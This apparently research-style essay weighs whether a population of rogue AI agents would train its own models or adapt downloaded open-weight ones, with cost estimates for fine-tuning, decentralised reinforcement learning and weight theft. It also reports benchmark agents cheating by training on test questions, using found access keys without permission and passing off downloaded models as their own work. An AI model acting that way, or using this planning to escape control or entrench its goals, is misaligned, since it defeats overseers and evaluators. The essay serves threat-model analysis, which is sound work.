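Kimi K2.5 took about 12 times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B. A rogue population that could gather only as much compute as Covenant-72B's participants did would need training methods 12 times as efficient as Moonshot's to match K2.5, even if decentralised training carried no penalty.

The time the whole field would take to become 12 times as efficient is ln(12) ÷ ln(annual gain).

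| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time to gain a factor of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, fast end of range | 5.3 times | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 3 times | 2.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 times | 2.4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 3.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end of range | 1.8 times | 4.2 years |

So the population would need a secret efficiency advantage worth roughly two to three years of everyone else's progress. By Epoch AI's rule, spreading the work over as many participants as Covenant-72B had would make training about 1.7 times less efficient. That would raise the necessary advantage from 12-fold to about 20-fold, adding six months of progress if efficiency improves threefold a year. Kimi K3 may have taken 40 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and making up that difference would require an advantage worth about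 3.4 years of progress, even without the penalty for spreading the work.

Other developers would keep improving while the agents did their research. If the agents spent a year on it and everyone else became 3 times as efficient, the agents would have to become 36 times as efficient to end up 12 times ahead. If they improved at double the usual pace, they would become 9 times as efficient each year, compared with 3 times for everyone else. It would take them about 2.3 years to get 12 times ahead, and they would have to keep all their findings secret.

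Combining many small improvements would probably lose some of their gains. The separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured multiplied to 21.7 times, but using the improvements together gave only 7.9 times. If the agents' discoveries overlapped to the same extent, they would need separate gains that multiplied to about 40 times to get a real gain of 12 times. That would take about nine improvements of 1.5 times each, instead of six.

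A single large breakthrough would avoid this problem, but it might help a small developer less. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at about 20-fold for 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360-fold for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the gain from a new method depended on scale to the same degree, a developer with a twelfth of the compute would get less than half of it.

Breakthroughs this large do happen. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek published the weights of R1 four months later. A rogue population might keep its advantage for longer because it wouldn't have to announce its discovery, whereas DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's release that reasoning models worked. But other developers could make the same discovery independently, and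 four months is less than half of an 8.6-month training run.

### How much AI is speeding up research

The best evidence on whether AI agents could find such methods comes from companies that already use agents for research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data.

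METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the 1.9 to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

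Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic, at least, believes it knows things that would help its competitors, which supports the idea that valuable methods can stay private. A population running a downloaded model wouldn't know those methods.

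The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a different explanation for the acceleration, which is that Anthropic was perhaps just late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, the best models' ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. OpenAI's models account for most of that change, and Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount about a year later. If so, much of Anthropic's speed-up came from a method other companies already had, and it would be poor evidence that AI agents can find new ones.

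METR had access to internal evidence that outsiders haven't seen, so its view deserves more weight. But even if METR is right, a doubling at a company with vast compute doesn't mean a rogue population could do the same. A doubling also wouldn't be enough to get 12 times ahead quickly.

### How well AI chooses experiments

A population with few chips would need to learn as much as possible from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

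Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and budget. They compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. A model that matched that attempt's result with half the compute scored 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a score of 2.3 and a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' scores have doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, while a human attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary. A rogue population could make about 28,000 attempts at $282 each for the price of an $8 million training run.

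A rogue AI would probably be using a weaker model than Opus 5.5, though. Epoch AI now gives Kimi K3 an ECI score of 157.3, close to the 157.7 of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.84 on TasteVal. If K3 is about as good as Opus 4.8 at choosing experiments, it would do slightly worse than the best human expert. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be better.

The results are weaker evidence that the models can make major discoveries. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Many used standard methods with well-chosen settings, and others combined or modified published ideas. None contained an important component new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this may partly reflect the tasks and the small budgets. Still, the models have only been shown to improve on known methods efficiently, and there is no evidence yet that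 they can find a new one worth a factor of 12.

The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The models have become much faster at matching a human expert's result, but they have not surpassed it at the same pace.

The models could check their progress with a reliable score, which made the tasks easier than real research in an important way. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that score in four of the tasks, the two models they tested scored about half as high. The drop wasn't statistically significant with only four tasks, but a rogue population wouldn't have a reliable score for questions such as whether a method will still work at a thousand times the scale.

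### Can labour replace compute?

Clever agents could plausibly make up for a shortage of chips. Learning twice as much from each hour of experiments is like having twice as long to run them. Models have been getting better at this quickly, and they can learn more from each experiment by thinking longer before the next one.

Jaffe and Sherburn combined their results with a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to estimate when AI could keep improving its own training methods without outside help. Progress would sustain itself under most of the assumptions they considered if the lab were fully automated, but under far fewer if a third of the research budget still went to human researchers. A rogue population has no human researchers to pay, which is one of the better arguments that it could train better models than it can download.

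But research also needs compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Counting that extra compute would reduce AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than 50%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because it doesn't cover the chips used for experiments.

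Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

According to this formula, doubling progress without more compute takes about 3.5 times as much labour. METR (2026) made the same guess in a July note on how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers.

If a rogue population had a twelfth of an open developer's research compute and the same amount of labour, it would make progress about a third as fast. It would need nearly 8 times the developer's labour to keep up, and 27 times to progress twice as fast as the developer. These figures depend on a simple formula that nobody has tested under such conditions, but they give an idea of how much work the extra agents would have to do.

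The agents also need chips to run on, which limits how many skilled researchers a rogue population can have. If it had a twelfth of the developer's chips and divided them between agents and experiments in the same way, it would also have a twelfth of the labour, and the formula would predict a twelfth of the progress. It might devote a larger share of its chips to research than a company with customers to serve, but it would need a much larger share to make up the difference.

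A lack of compute could also limit what the agents gained from their discoveries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping without enough training compute to take advantage of them. In that case, no private method could close a twelvefold gap. Reality is probably less extreme, since some methods help at every scale. But the largest gains Gundlach and colleagues found depended heavily on scale, so a small developer can't rely on better research to replace a large training run.

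The evidence suggests that labour can partly replace compute, especially when the agents are refining known methods. A population might gain a private advantage of 2 or 3 this way. An advantage of 12 would probably require a major discovery and experiments large enough to show its value.

### Open developers have AI researchers too

Even a large improvement in AI research ability wouldn't by itself favour a rogue population, because open developers can use the same models for their own research and get access to them sooner. Moonshot, for example, can use its next model before releasing it, whereas the population has to wait until it can download the model.

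If AI labour makes everyone's research twice as productive, a stays the same, but the best open model improves faster, so a long training run becomes a worse bet. In that respect, the acceleration METR found is more of a problem than an opportunity for a rogue population, at least if it spreads to open developers.

The population could also gain an advantage by stealing a method from a leading closed company instead of discovering one, since the method only has to be unknown to open developers. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it has methods worth stealing. But the population would still need enough compute to use the method before others learned it, and if it could break into such a company, it might prefer to steal the finished model.

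## Adapting a downloaded model to the population's own goals

A private advantage of a factor of 2 or 3 in training methods wouldn't let a rogue population catch up with Moonshot from random weights, but it might be enough to improve a model that Moonshot had already trained. The population would start with the benefit of Moonshot's compute and would only have to beat the model it started from. So the useful comparison is between a downloaded model and the same model after further training.

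Further training may add little to the capabilities of a model that its developer has already post-trained heavily, and a better model may soon come out anyway. But a population might still want to train the model to replace the goals its developer gave it.

### Training on examples

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects examples of good work and trains the model to predict them token by token, as in pretraining. A population might use records of its own agents completing jobs that paid well.

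Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B this way on 14.8 billion tokens of conversations, code, maths and agents' work. The compute was

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

which is just over 1% of what the pretraining took, and would cost about $9,000 on rented H100s. On IFEval, a test of whether models obey precise instructions, the resulting chat model scored 64.7%, against 45.5% for K2-Chat. Fine-tuning can also make a model forget things that the examples leave out. To prevent this, Lidin and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the later stage, where it made up a fifth of the data.

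Fine-tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same number of tokens would cost about $13,000. The main obstacle is memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, changing every weight takes about 44 terabytes, which would fill more than 550 H100s. The population would need all of these GPUs in one place, with fast connections between them, but only for about half a day.

Low-rank adapters avoid most of this. The trainer leaves the downloaded weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. A model's weights sit in large grids, and a typical grid in Covenant-72B has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. The adapter replaces a grid W with

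W + B × A

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they hold about 262,000 numbers between them, 0.4% as many as W. The machines need gradients and optimiser records for those numbers only, and they do about a third less arithmetic because they never work out how the fixed weights should change. With adapters, the population could fine-tune K3.1 Pro on slightly more than the 35 chips it needs to run the model. At the usual efficiency that would take about five days and cost around $9,000.

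A correction this small probably can't teach a model much that is new to it. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that train other models. One agent made many small attempts, each using adapters and a few hundred examples, and few of them helped. The better runs usually changed all the weights. But those agents started from raw pretrained models, which still had to learn when to stop writing. A population that starts from a finished model has less to teach, so adapters might work better for it.

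### Training on checked attempts

Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of good work, while reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to check the results. Reinforcement learning can therefore, in principle, train a model to perform better than the available examples.

INTELLECT-2, the model that Prime Intellect made from QwQ-32B, is the best-documented case of doing this on scattered machines. The paper *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 maths or programming problems. An attempt scored 1 if the answer was right or the code passed every test, and 0 otherwise. The model learned from the difference between good and bad attempts at the same problem, so if all 16 succeeded or all failed, the system discarded them and collected more.

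This suits scattered machines because workers don't have to communicate with each other during an attempt. Each one downloads the current weights, generates text and sends the text back. Generating attempts took about 4.5 times as much compute as updating the weights, so more than 80% of the work could happen anywhere. Sending out each new 62-gigabyte version of the weights took 14 minutes on average, and the workers kept using an older version in the meantime. In a smaller experiment, learning from attempts by versions up to four steps old did no measurable harm.

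Prime Intellect ran the weight updates on a central cluster that it controlled. A rogue population would need a similar cluster, and anyone who found it could interrupt the training run.

The workers also need enough memory to run the model. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes, which requires at least three gaming cards. Home computers therefore can't help much with K3.1 Pro. They could help adapt a model of about INTELLECT-2's size, which is the size that a population running on home computers would want.

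For all this work, INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than the model it started from.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the large amount of reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already undergone. They also found QwQ-32B harder to train stably than another model built on the same pretrained base, and they suspect that each round of reinforcement learning makes the next one harder. The small loss on IFEval probably came from training only on maths and programming.

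That is discouraging for a population that starts from K3.1 Pro, which has also had plenty of reinforcement learning. But Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from K3 with this kind of training, so K3 still had room to improve. INTELLECT-2's runs lasted two weeks, and Moonshot could presumably do much more training than that.

The need for checkable results is a bigger limit on what a population could gain. A program can check a maths answer or a piece of code in seconds, so open developers already train their models on huge numbers of these problems. Progress on the population's own goals is slower to score. The agents would have to wait weeks to learn whether a customer came back or a server stayed online for a month, and each result would depend partly on luck. The downloaded model has therefore already had most of the training that is easiest to do.

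### How well AI agents train other models

A rogue population would have to do this work without human engineers. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents can do it on their own. It gave each agent one of four small pretrained models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters), one of seven benchmarks to improve it on, one H100 GPU and ten hours. The agent had to find its own training data and write its own training program.

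The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models. Without the agents' training, the models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so much of what the agents taught them was how to lay out an answer.

Agents did better when training models for narrow jobs. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own version scored 67%. Another got SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for the official version, which Hugging Face had trained to use tools. But Google and Hugging Face wanted models that were good at many things, while the agents were free to sacrifice other abilities. Each attempt cost up to $30 for the GPU, plus roughly $25 for Opus 4.6.

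Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by using access keys they had come across to generate data without permission. Others downloaded the developer's finished model and submitted it as their own work. This broke the rules because the test was about training, but a rogue population has no such rules. On average, the finished models scored more than twice as high as those the best agent trained, so downloading was the right choice except on the few narrow jobs where an agent did better.

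The agents have improved since March. The table combines the original results with newer ones that Gao and colleagues report from version 1.1 of the test. Some of the newer results come from the test's official leaderboard. Gao and colleagues produced the others, giving the agents extra written guidance and a collection of datasets.

| Model running the agent | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
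| None (models left untrained) | Both | 7.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Original | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Original | 23.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.1, with guidance | 29.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1, official | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.1, official | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.1, with guidance | 36.4% |
| None (developers' own versions) | Both | 51.1% |

The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. GPT-5.4 scored 20.2% on the original test and 26.2% with the extra guidance, so about six points of the apparent progress may come from the change in conditions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also used a larger model as a teacher in 10 of its 28 attempts, which the rules allow and a population would surely do too.

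In March, Import AI predicted that within two years agents would be able to pick an objective, find an open-weight model and improve it for that purpose on their own. Agents can already do part of this for very small models when somebody supplies the objective and a score. But PostTrainBench starts from raw pretrained models, which leave a lot of room for easy improvement. A population would be improving a finished model that skilled engineers had already worked on, and INTELLECT-2 suggests this is much harder.

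### How long the improvement lasts

Gao and colleagues also provide one of the few direct comparisons between a specialised model and general ones. To train a model to be good at post-training other models, they built 281 practice tasks, had leading models attempt them, and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 324 best sessions. This model has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. Fine-tuning raised its score on PostTrainBench from 13.1% to 30.0%.

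That put it level with GLM-5.2 and slightly ahead of GPT-5.5, which scored 27.8% at medium effort. This is a strong result for a model small enough to fit on a gaming card. But when Gao and colleagues published it in November 2026, the general-purpose DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash already scored six points higher on the same specialised task.

The Kimi models give a rough idea of how fast general progress catches up with specialised training. Kimi K2.5, released in January, scored 10.3% on the original test, and K3, released in July, scored 32.0% on version 1.1. After subtracting six points for the change in the test, the gain is about 16 points in six months, almost the same as Gao and colleagues got from specialised training. At that pace, a population that stuck with its specialised model would lose its advantage in about half a year. This estimate is based on one skill and a few models, so it could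 easily be off by a factor of two.

Preparation uses up some of that time. If a population had started the day K3's weights came out and taken two months, as Harvey did with its legal model, it would have had its improved model for only one or two months before K3.1 Pro appeared.

However, a new release doesn't necessarily erase a specialist's lead. Harvey's model fully completed nearly twice as many comprehensive legal tasks as K3 did, while K3.1 Pro scored only five points higher than K3 on Moonshot's own coding test. General models improve fastest at what their developers train them for, which includes programming and apparently AI research. A population working in an obscure business might therefore keep its advantage through several releases.

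Specialisation could also remain worthwhile for longer with small models. A population that has only home computers couldn't use GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so it would have to compare a specialised 35-billion-parameter model with the next general model of about that size. That general model would need more than double Qwen3.6's score to match the specialised one.

Whether an improvement is worth its cost also depends on how many agents use it. Renting enough chips to run one copy of K3.1 Pro costs about $50,000 a month. If the agents earn about as much as their chips cost, and further training makes them 10% more productive for three months, the improvement is worth about $15,000 per copy. After paying for the data and a few failed attempts, a population with one copy would barely recover the $9,000 to $13,000 cost of fine-tuning. With a hundred copies, it would recover that cost many times over,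 because it has to train the model only once.

### Repeating the work on a new model

An adapter made for one model won't fit another whose weight matrices are a different size. An adapter made for K3 should fit K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made from K3, but it might not help.

The data is easier to reuse. Gao and colleagues trained a second, smaller model on the same examples, and its score rose from 7.7% to 16.5%. The larger model gained almost twice as much, so in this case at least, good examples helped a better model more.

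Reusing the data also saves most of the cost. After Gao and colleagues improved the agents' instructions, about 56% of the sampled practice sessions passed their filters. At that rate, they would have needed about 580 sessions to keep 324. Each could last five hours, so if each used one GPU at $2 an hour, the total would be up to about $6,000, not counting the models that ran the agents. Fine-tuning on the results costs very little by comparison. If the 1,240 pieces they split the sessions into averaged 100,000 tokens, four passes over them would take about six hours on one H100.

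How the examples were chosen also mattered a great deal. On a shorter version of PostTrainBench, the fine-tuned model scored 53.3%. It scored 30.7% when Gao and colleagues removed only the sessions with bad working habits, and 26.1% when they removed only those that hadn't improved the model being trained. Once a population had worked out how to choose its examples, it could reuse the same filters every time.

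Examples go out of date, though, because they show how earlier models did the job, and a new model that is already better has little to learn from them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, would probably gain nothing from examples that take a student model to 30%. Tasks with automatic checks should last longer, since a stronger model can still learn from its own attempts until it succeeds every time. INTELLECT-2's developers found that training hardly improved a smaller model until they removed the problems that were too easy or too hard for it. A population would therefore have to keep finding harder tasks as the models improved.

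This is still much better than repeating a pretraining run. A population could download each new model, try it unchanged, and fine-tune it only if the old examples still helped.

### Whether the new model shares the population's goals

So far the argument has assumed that a rogue population cares only about how capable a model is. But the model also partly determines what the agents use their abilities for. If the agents switch to a model with different aims, they may effectively have replaced themselves, even though the population's machines keep running.

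*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) summarises the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that any intelligent system has a drive to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system keep pursuing it. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), building a successor that shares your goals is essentially the same problem as keeping your own goals stable. The law professor Peter Salib concludes that AIs would hesitate to build successors they couldn't align, for much the same reasons that people should.

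If that is right, a population has a reason not to download a new model, and a stronger reason not to train one from scratch. A model that starts from random weights has no goals, and training it to predict web text wouldn't particularly push it towards the population's. The agents would have to instil their goals afterwards, which is a problem human developers haven't solved. A downloaded model is at least finished, so the agents could test its behaviour before they gave it control of anything. They would disturb their existing goals least by keeping their current model and adapting it lightly, but then they would fall further behind with every new release.

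AIs might be better than people at passing on their goals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that AI systems already aligned by people should help align the next ones, and predicts that they will do this better than humans would. A rogue population would also have a motive to try hard to pass on its goals, but it might not be able to, and *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent may not fully understand its own goals.

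The obvious way to pass on the population's goals would be to fine-tune the new model on records of the old one's behaviour, but Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this has limits. Their model did well at the kinds of task its examples covered but poorly on a writing test where the best agents use a larger model as a teacher, because none of the examples showed that strategy. A model might likewise adopt its predecessor's goals in familiar situations but behave quite differently in new ones. However, the experiment measured skills rather than goals, and nobody knows how well goals transfer.

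A better open release can erase the advantage of training a model in a specialised skill, but no developer is likely to publish a model that puts a rogue population's interests ahead of its users'. If the population needs such a model, it has to repeat the training each time it switches to a new download, however capable. This justifies adapting a downloaded model, but not pretraining one, unless fine-tuning turns out not to change a model's aims reliably enough.

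### Goals in text files

All this assumes that the population's goals are in its weights, but for many of today's agents they are mostly in text. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework. These agents differ from one another in a small set of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, that describe each agent's personality and what it is trying to do. A language model does the thinking, and the agent can switch to any model from any provider while keeping its files. Copying the files takes about a second, whereas copying the weights of a large model means moving a terabyte or more.

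A population of such agents would remain the same population after switching to a better downloaded model, because it would keep the files that state its goals, much as a company keeps its policies when it changes suppliers. But the new model might interpret those files differently. It could be more cautious, give up sooner or refuse some of the instructions, because the weights affect how faithfully an agent pursues its goals. The agents could run a few copies on the new model first to check whether they behave as expected.

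So the goal-preservation argument is strongest for a model that escapes with its own weights, and perhaps with aims it acquired in training. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that agents that copy only their text files will become a problem sooner, since they need much less skill to spread. If it is right, the first rogue populations will have the least reason to protect their goals by training a model.

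Competition within a population might also weaken any reluctance to switch models. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that agents that edit their own files are in effect mutating, and that the versions best at spreading will become more common. If some agents refused to change models while others moved to each new release, the ones that moved would probably earn more and make more copies. After a few releases, most of the population might descend from agents that never minded switching.

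## What changes if open releases stop

If developers stopped publishing weights, a rogue population would keep the models it had but would have no better model to download. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that developers can't revoke access to a model once its weights are out. A copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro fits on one ordinary hard drive. The open-weight bar would therefore stay at its current level.

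Training would be easier to justify if open releases stopped. While releases continue, a newly published method helps the population only until the next open model uses it too. After a stop, B in the break-even condition (C × a ÷ p > B) would stay fixed at the compute used to train one ageing model, and a would compare the population's methods with those that model's developer used. Every better method that anyone published would then bring the population closer to breaking even.

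### Catching up with a model that has stopped improving

Suppose releases had ended with Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A population that could gather only 4.75 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as Covenant-72B's participants used, would be about 12 times short. If training methods become g times as efficient each year and the population's compute grows by a factor of h, the number of years it needs to catch up is

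ln(12) ÷ (ln g + ln h)

If efficiency triples each year and compute doesn't grow, the wait is about 2.3 years. The table gives the wait in years for other rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute stays the same | Compute grows 1.35 times a year | Compute doubles each year | Compute grows 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 8.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 1.44 times | 6.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
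| 2.1 times | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 3 times | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

If a population spent the same amount every year, its compute would grow by a factor of about 1.35 per year because hardware gets cheaper. Fivefold growth is slightly faster than the growth from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B.

The 1.44 row applies if researchers also stop publishing their methods and the population has to find its own. By Greenblatt's formula, a population with the same amount of labour as a developer but a twelfth of its research compute would become 1.44 times as efficient each year, while the developer would become 3 times as efficient. If compute doesn't grow, losing access to published methods would therefore lengthen the wait from 2.3 years to 6.8.

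Open developers who stop releasing weights could easily stop publishing their methods too, since they often describe those methods in reports released with the weights. But universities would probably keep publishing, so the real figure might fall between the two figures.

Even the 2.3-year estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the population starts with methods as good as Moonshot's, which Covenant-72B's developers didn't have. If it started with Covenant-72B's methods, the gap in effective compute would be about 110-fold and would take 4.3 years to close at the same rate.

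Rogue AIs would also have a stronger model to match if releases stopped now. Matching Kimi K3 would take them 3.4 years even with Moonshot's methods. With the penalty for scattered machines and Covenant-72B's weaker methods, the gap is about 340-fold and it would take them 5.3 years. These estimates exclude the extra post-training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro.

A richer population could act sooner by paying for the 19-month, $80 million run on scattered rented chips that would match K3's compute. If methods kept improving threefold a year, it would do better to wait six months, because the run would then take 11 months, cost about $45 million and finish two months earlier than with an immediate start. Since the target would stay fixed, the population could be fairly confident of getting a model about as good as K3.

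But it already has K3.

### Continuing from the last open model

A population that wants something better than the last open release would usually do best to train that release further. Let E stand for the population's effective compute, C × a ÷ p. A model trained from scratch gets the benefit of E. A downloaded model already has the benefit of B, and further training adds f × E, where f is how useful new compute is to the old model compared with a fresh one. Training from scratch gives the better model only if

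E > B ÷ (1 − f)

If new compute is as useful to the old model as to a new one, f is 1 and training from scratch never produces a better model. If it is half as useful to the old model, E has to reach twice B. A population that was short by a factor of 12 is then short by a factor of 24, which takes 2.9 years to make up if progress is threefold a year. If f is 0.9, the wait is 4.4 years. The simple 2.3-year calculation applies only if the old model can't learn anything more (f = 0).

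The formula treats all training compute as interchangeable, but reinforcement learning on a model that has had little of it can improve the model far more than the same compute spent on pretraining, as DeepSeek found with R1. So f might start above 1 and then fall as the easy gains ran out.

The compute would allow a lot of further training at first. If a population split the 4.75 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Covenant-72B between generating attempts and learning from them, in the same proportions as INTELLECT-2's developers, K3.1 Pro could generate about 1.9 trillion tokens of attempts. The gains would still depend on a supply of harder tasks with reliable checks, and on finding easier steps towards any task the model always failed. K3.1 Pro's size and basic design are also fixed, so using a much more efficient new design might mean training a new model from scratch, which would lower f.

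The model's knowledge would also go out of date. An agent that earns money by programming needs information about current software, and the training data of a model released in 2026 would include nothing about software written in 2028. The population could fix this by pretraining the model on newer text. Training on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $900,000 on rented H100s, a thirtieth of what K3's pretraining would cost.

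Past releases give a rough idea of the total gain. DeepSeek gained seven ECI points from R1, and Moonshot gained about ten between K2 and K2.6. The frontier advances about 14 points a year, so these gains were worth six to nine months of progress. INTELLECT-2 gained almost nothing. A population might manage one such improvement fairly cheaply, but there is no evidence that it could keep improving a single old base for years.

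### Different kinds of stop

**Every developer stops.** The calculations above describe this case best. The rogue AI population would fall further behind closed models even if it steadily trained its own models. At 14 points a year, the eight-point ECI gap of early 2026 would grow to about 22 points after a year without releases. Training could keep the gap smaller than that, but companies and governments would still have much better models to use against the rogue AIs.

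**Withholding only the largest models** would do little to stop the bar rising, because smaller models keep catching up with older large ones. Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of the training compute. If developers published nothing bigger than K2.5, their releases might still overtake K3.1 Pro within a year or so. A population on home computers would hardly be affected, since it can't run the largest models anyway and would keep getting better small ones for free.

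A rule based on rank would delay releases instead of ending them. Suppose a government blocked the release of any model in the world's top ten until ten others had passed it. The best downloadable model would then trail the frontier but improve just as fast, so rogue AIs would still have to train better and better models to beat it.

Some developers already keep their best models closed, with little effect so far on the quality of the models people can download. Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through its own service, but in Epoch AI's data it scored 144.9, slightly below a smaller Qwen model whose weights Alibaba had published two months earlier. Alibaba also kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed. It scored 149.1, but within three weeks Z.ai and Moonshot had both published open models that scored higher.

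Meta is a better example of a company whose decision made a difference. It published the weights of its Llama models but kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. Muse Spark scored 155.1, and the best open model that month scored 151.6. Releasing the weights would have given rogue agents a model of that standard about three months before K3 did. Meta still publishes smaller models, such as Muse Glimmer, which *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) links to as an example of an open model that runs on a personal device.

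If only one country stopped open releases, the effect would depend on which country it was. Hedlin notes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese. If American companies stopped releasing theirs, the best downloadable model would still be K3.1 Pro, and its successor would probably come from China too.

If Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, the best downloadable model would stay the same until another developer released a better one, which might not take long. When OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored five points below the best Chinese open model, a gap of about four months at the recent pace of progress. In December 2026, Amazon's Ergo was close behind K3.1 Pro. Reflection AI, an American startup, has also released an open model, Beam, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Nvidia has invested about $800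 million in the company. But American developers have used Chinese models to build their own, so they might progress more slowly without new Chinese releases.

After open releases stop, a single leak or theft of model weights could undo years of restraint, because rogue AIs would then have to train a model better than the one that got out. That bar would probably be higher than any open release would have set, since the stolen model could be one of the most capable closed models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says closed-model companies are investing vast resources to prevent leaks and theft (CNAS, 2024).

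The possibility of a leak also makes training from scratch less attractive. Suppose, for illustration, that a frontier model's weights have a 20% chance of leaking each year. Over the 3.4 years that the population might need to match K3's compute, the chance of at least one leak would be about 53%. If a leak happened, the population would have spent years on a model worse than one it could download, which is the same problem it faces today. If the population stole the weights itself, it would have a model that nobody else outside the company had, without having to train one.

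### What the United States has done

In July 2026 the American government was considering measures against Chinese open models, mainly restrictions on their use by American companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary had raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese developers, and that the Commerce Department had considered putting several of them on the Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use their models.

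Dozens of companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models. The version published by Microsoft (2026) argues that these models give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed the letter but Anthropic didn't. Anthropic said in a statement that it had never advocated a ban. Amodei wants safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed, along with chip controls and measures against large-scale distillation.

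Amodei also argued that banning Chinese models in the United States would do little about the real threat, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). This argument applies even more strongly to rogue agents. A ban on use wouldn't stop them from downloading models, and it would slow improvement in the models available to them only if Chinese developers lost enough business to make publishing pointless.

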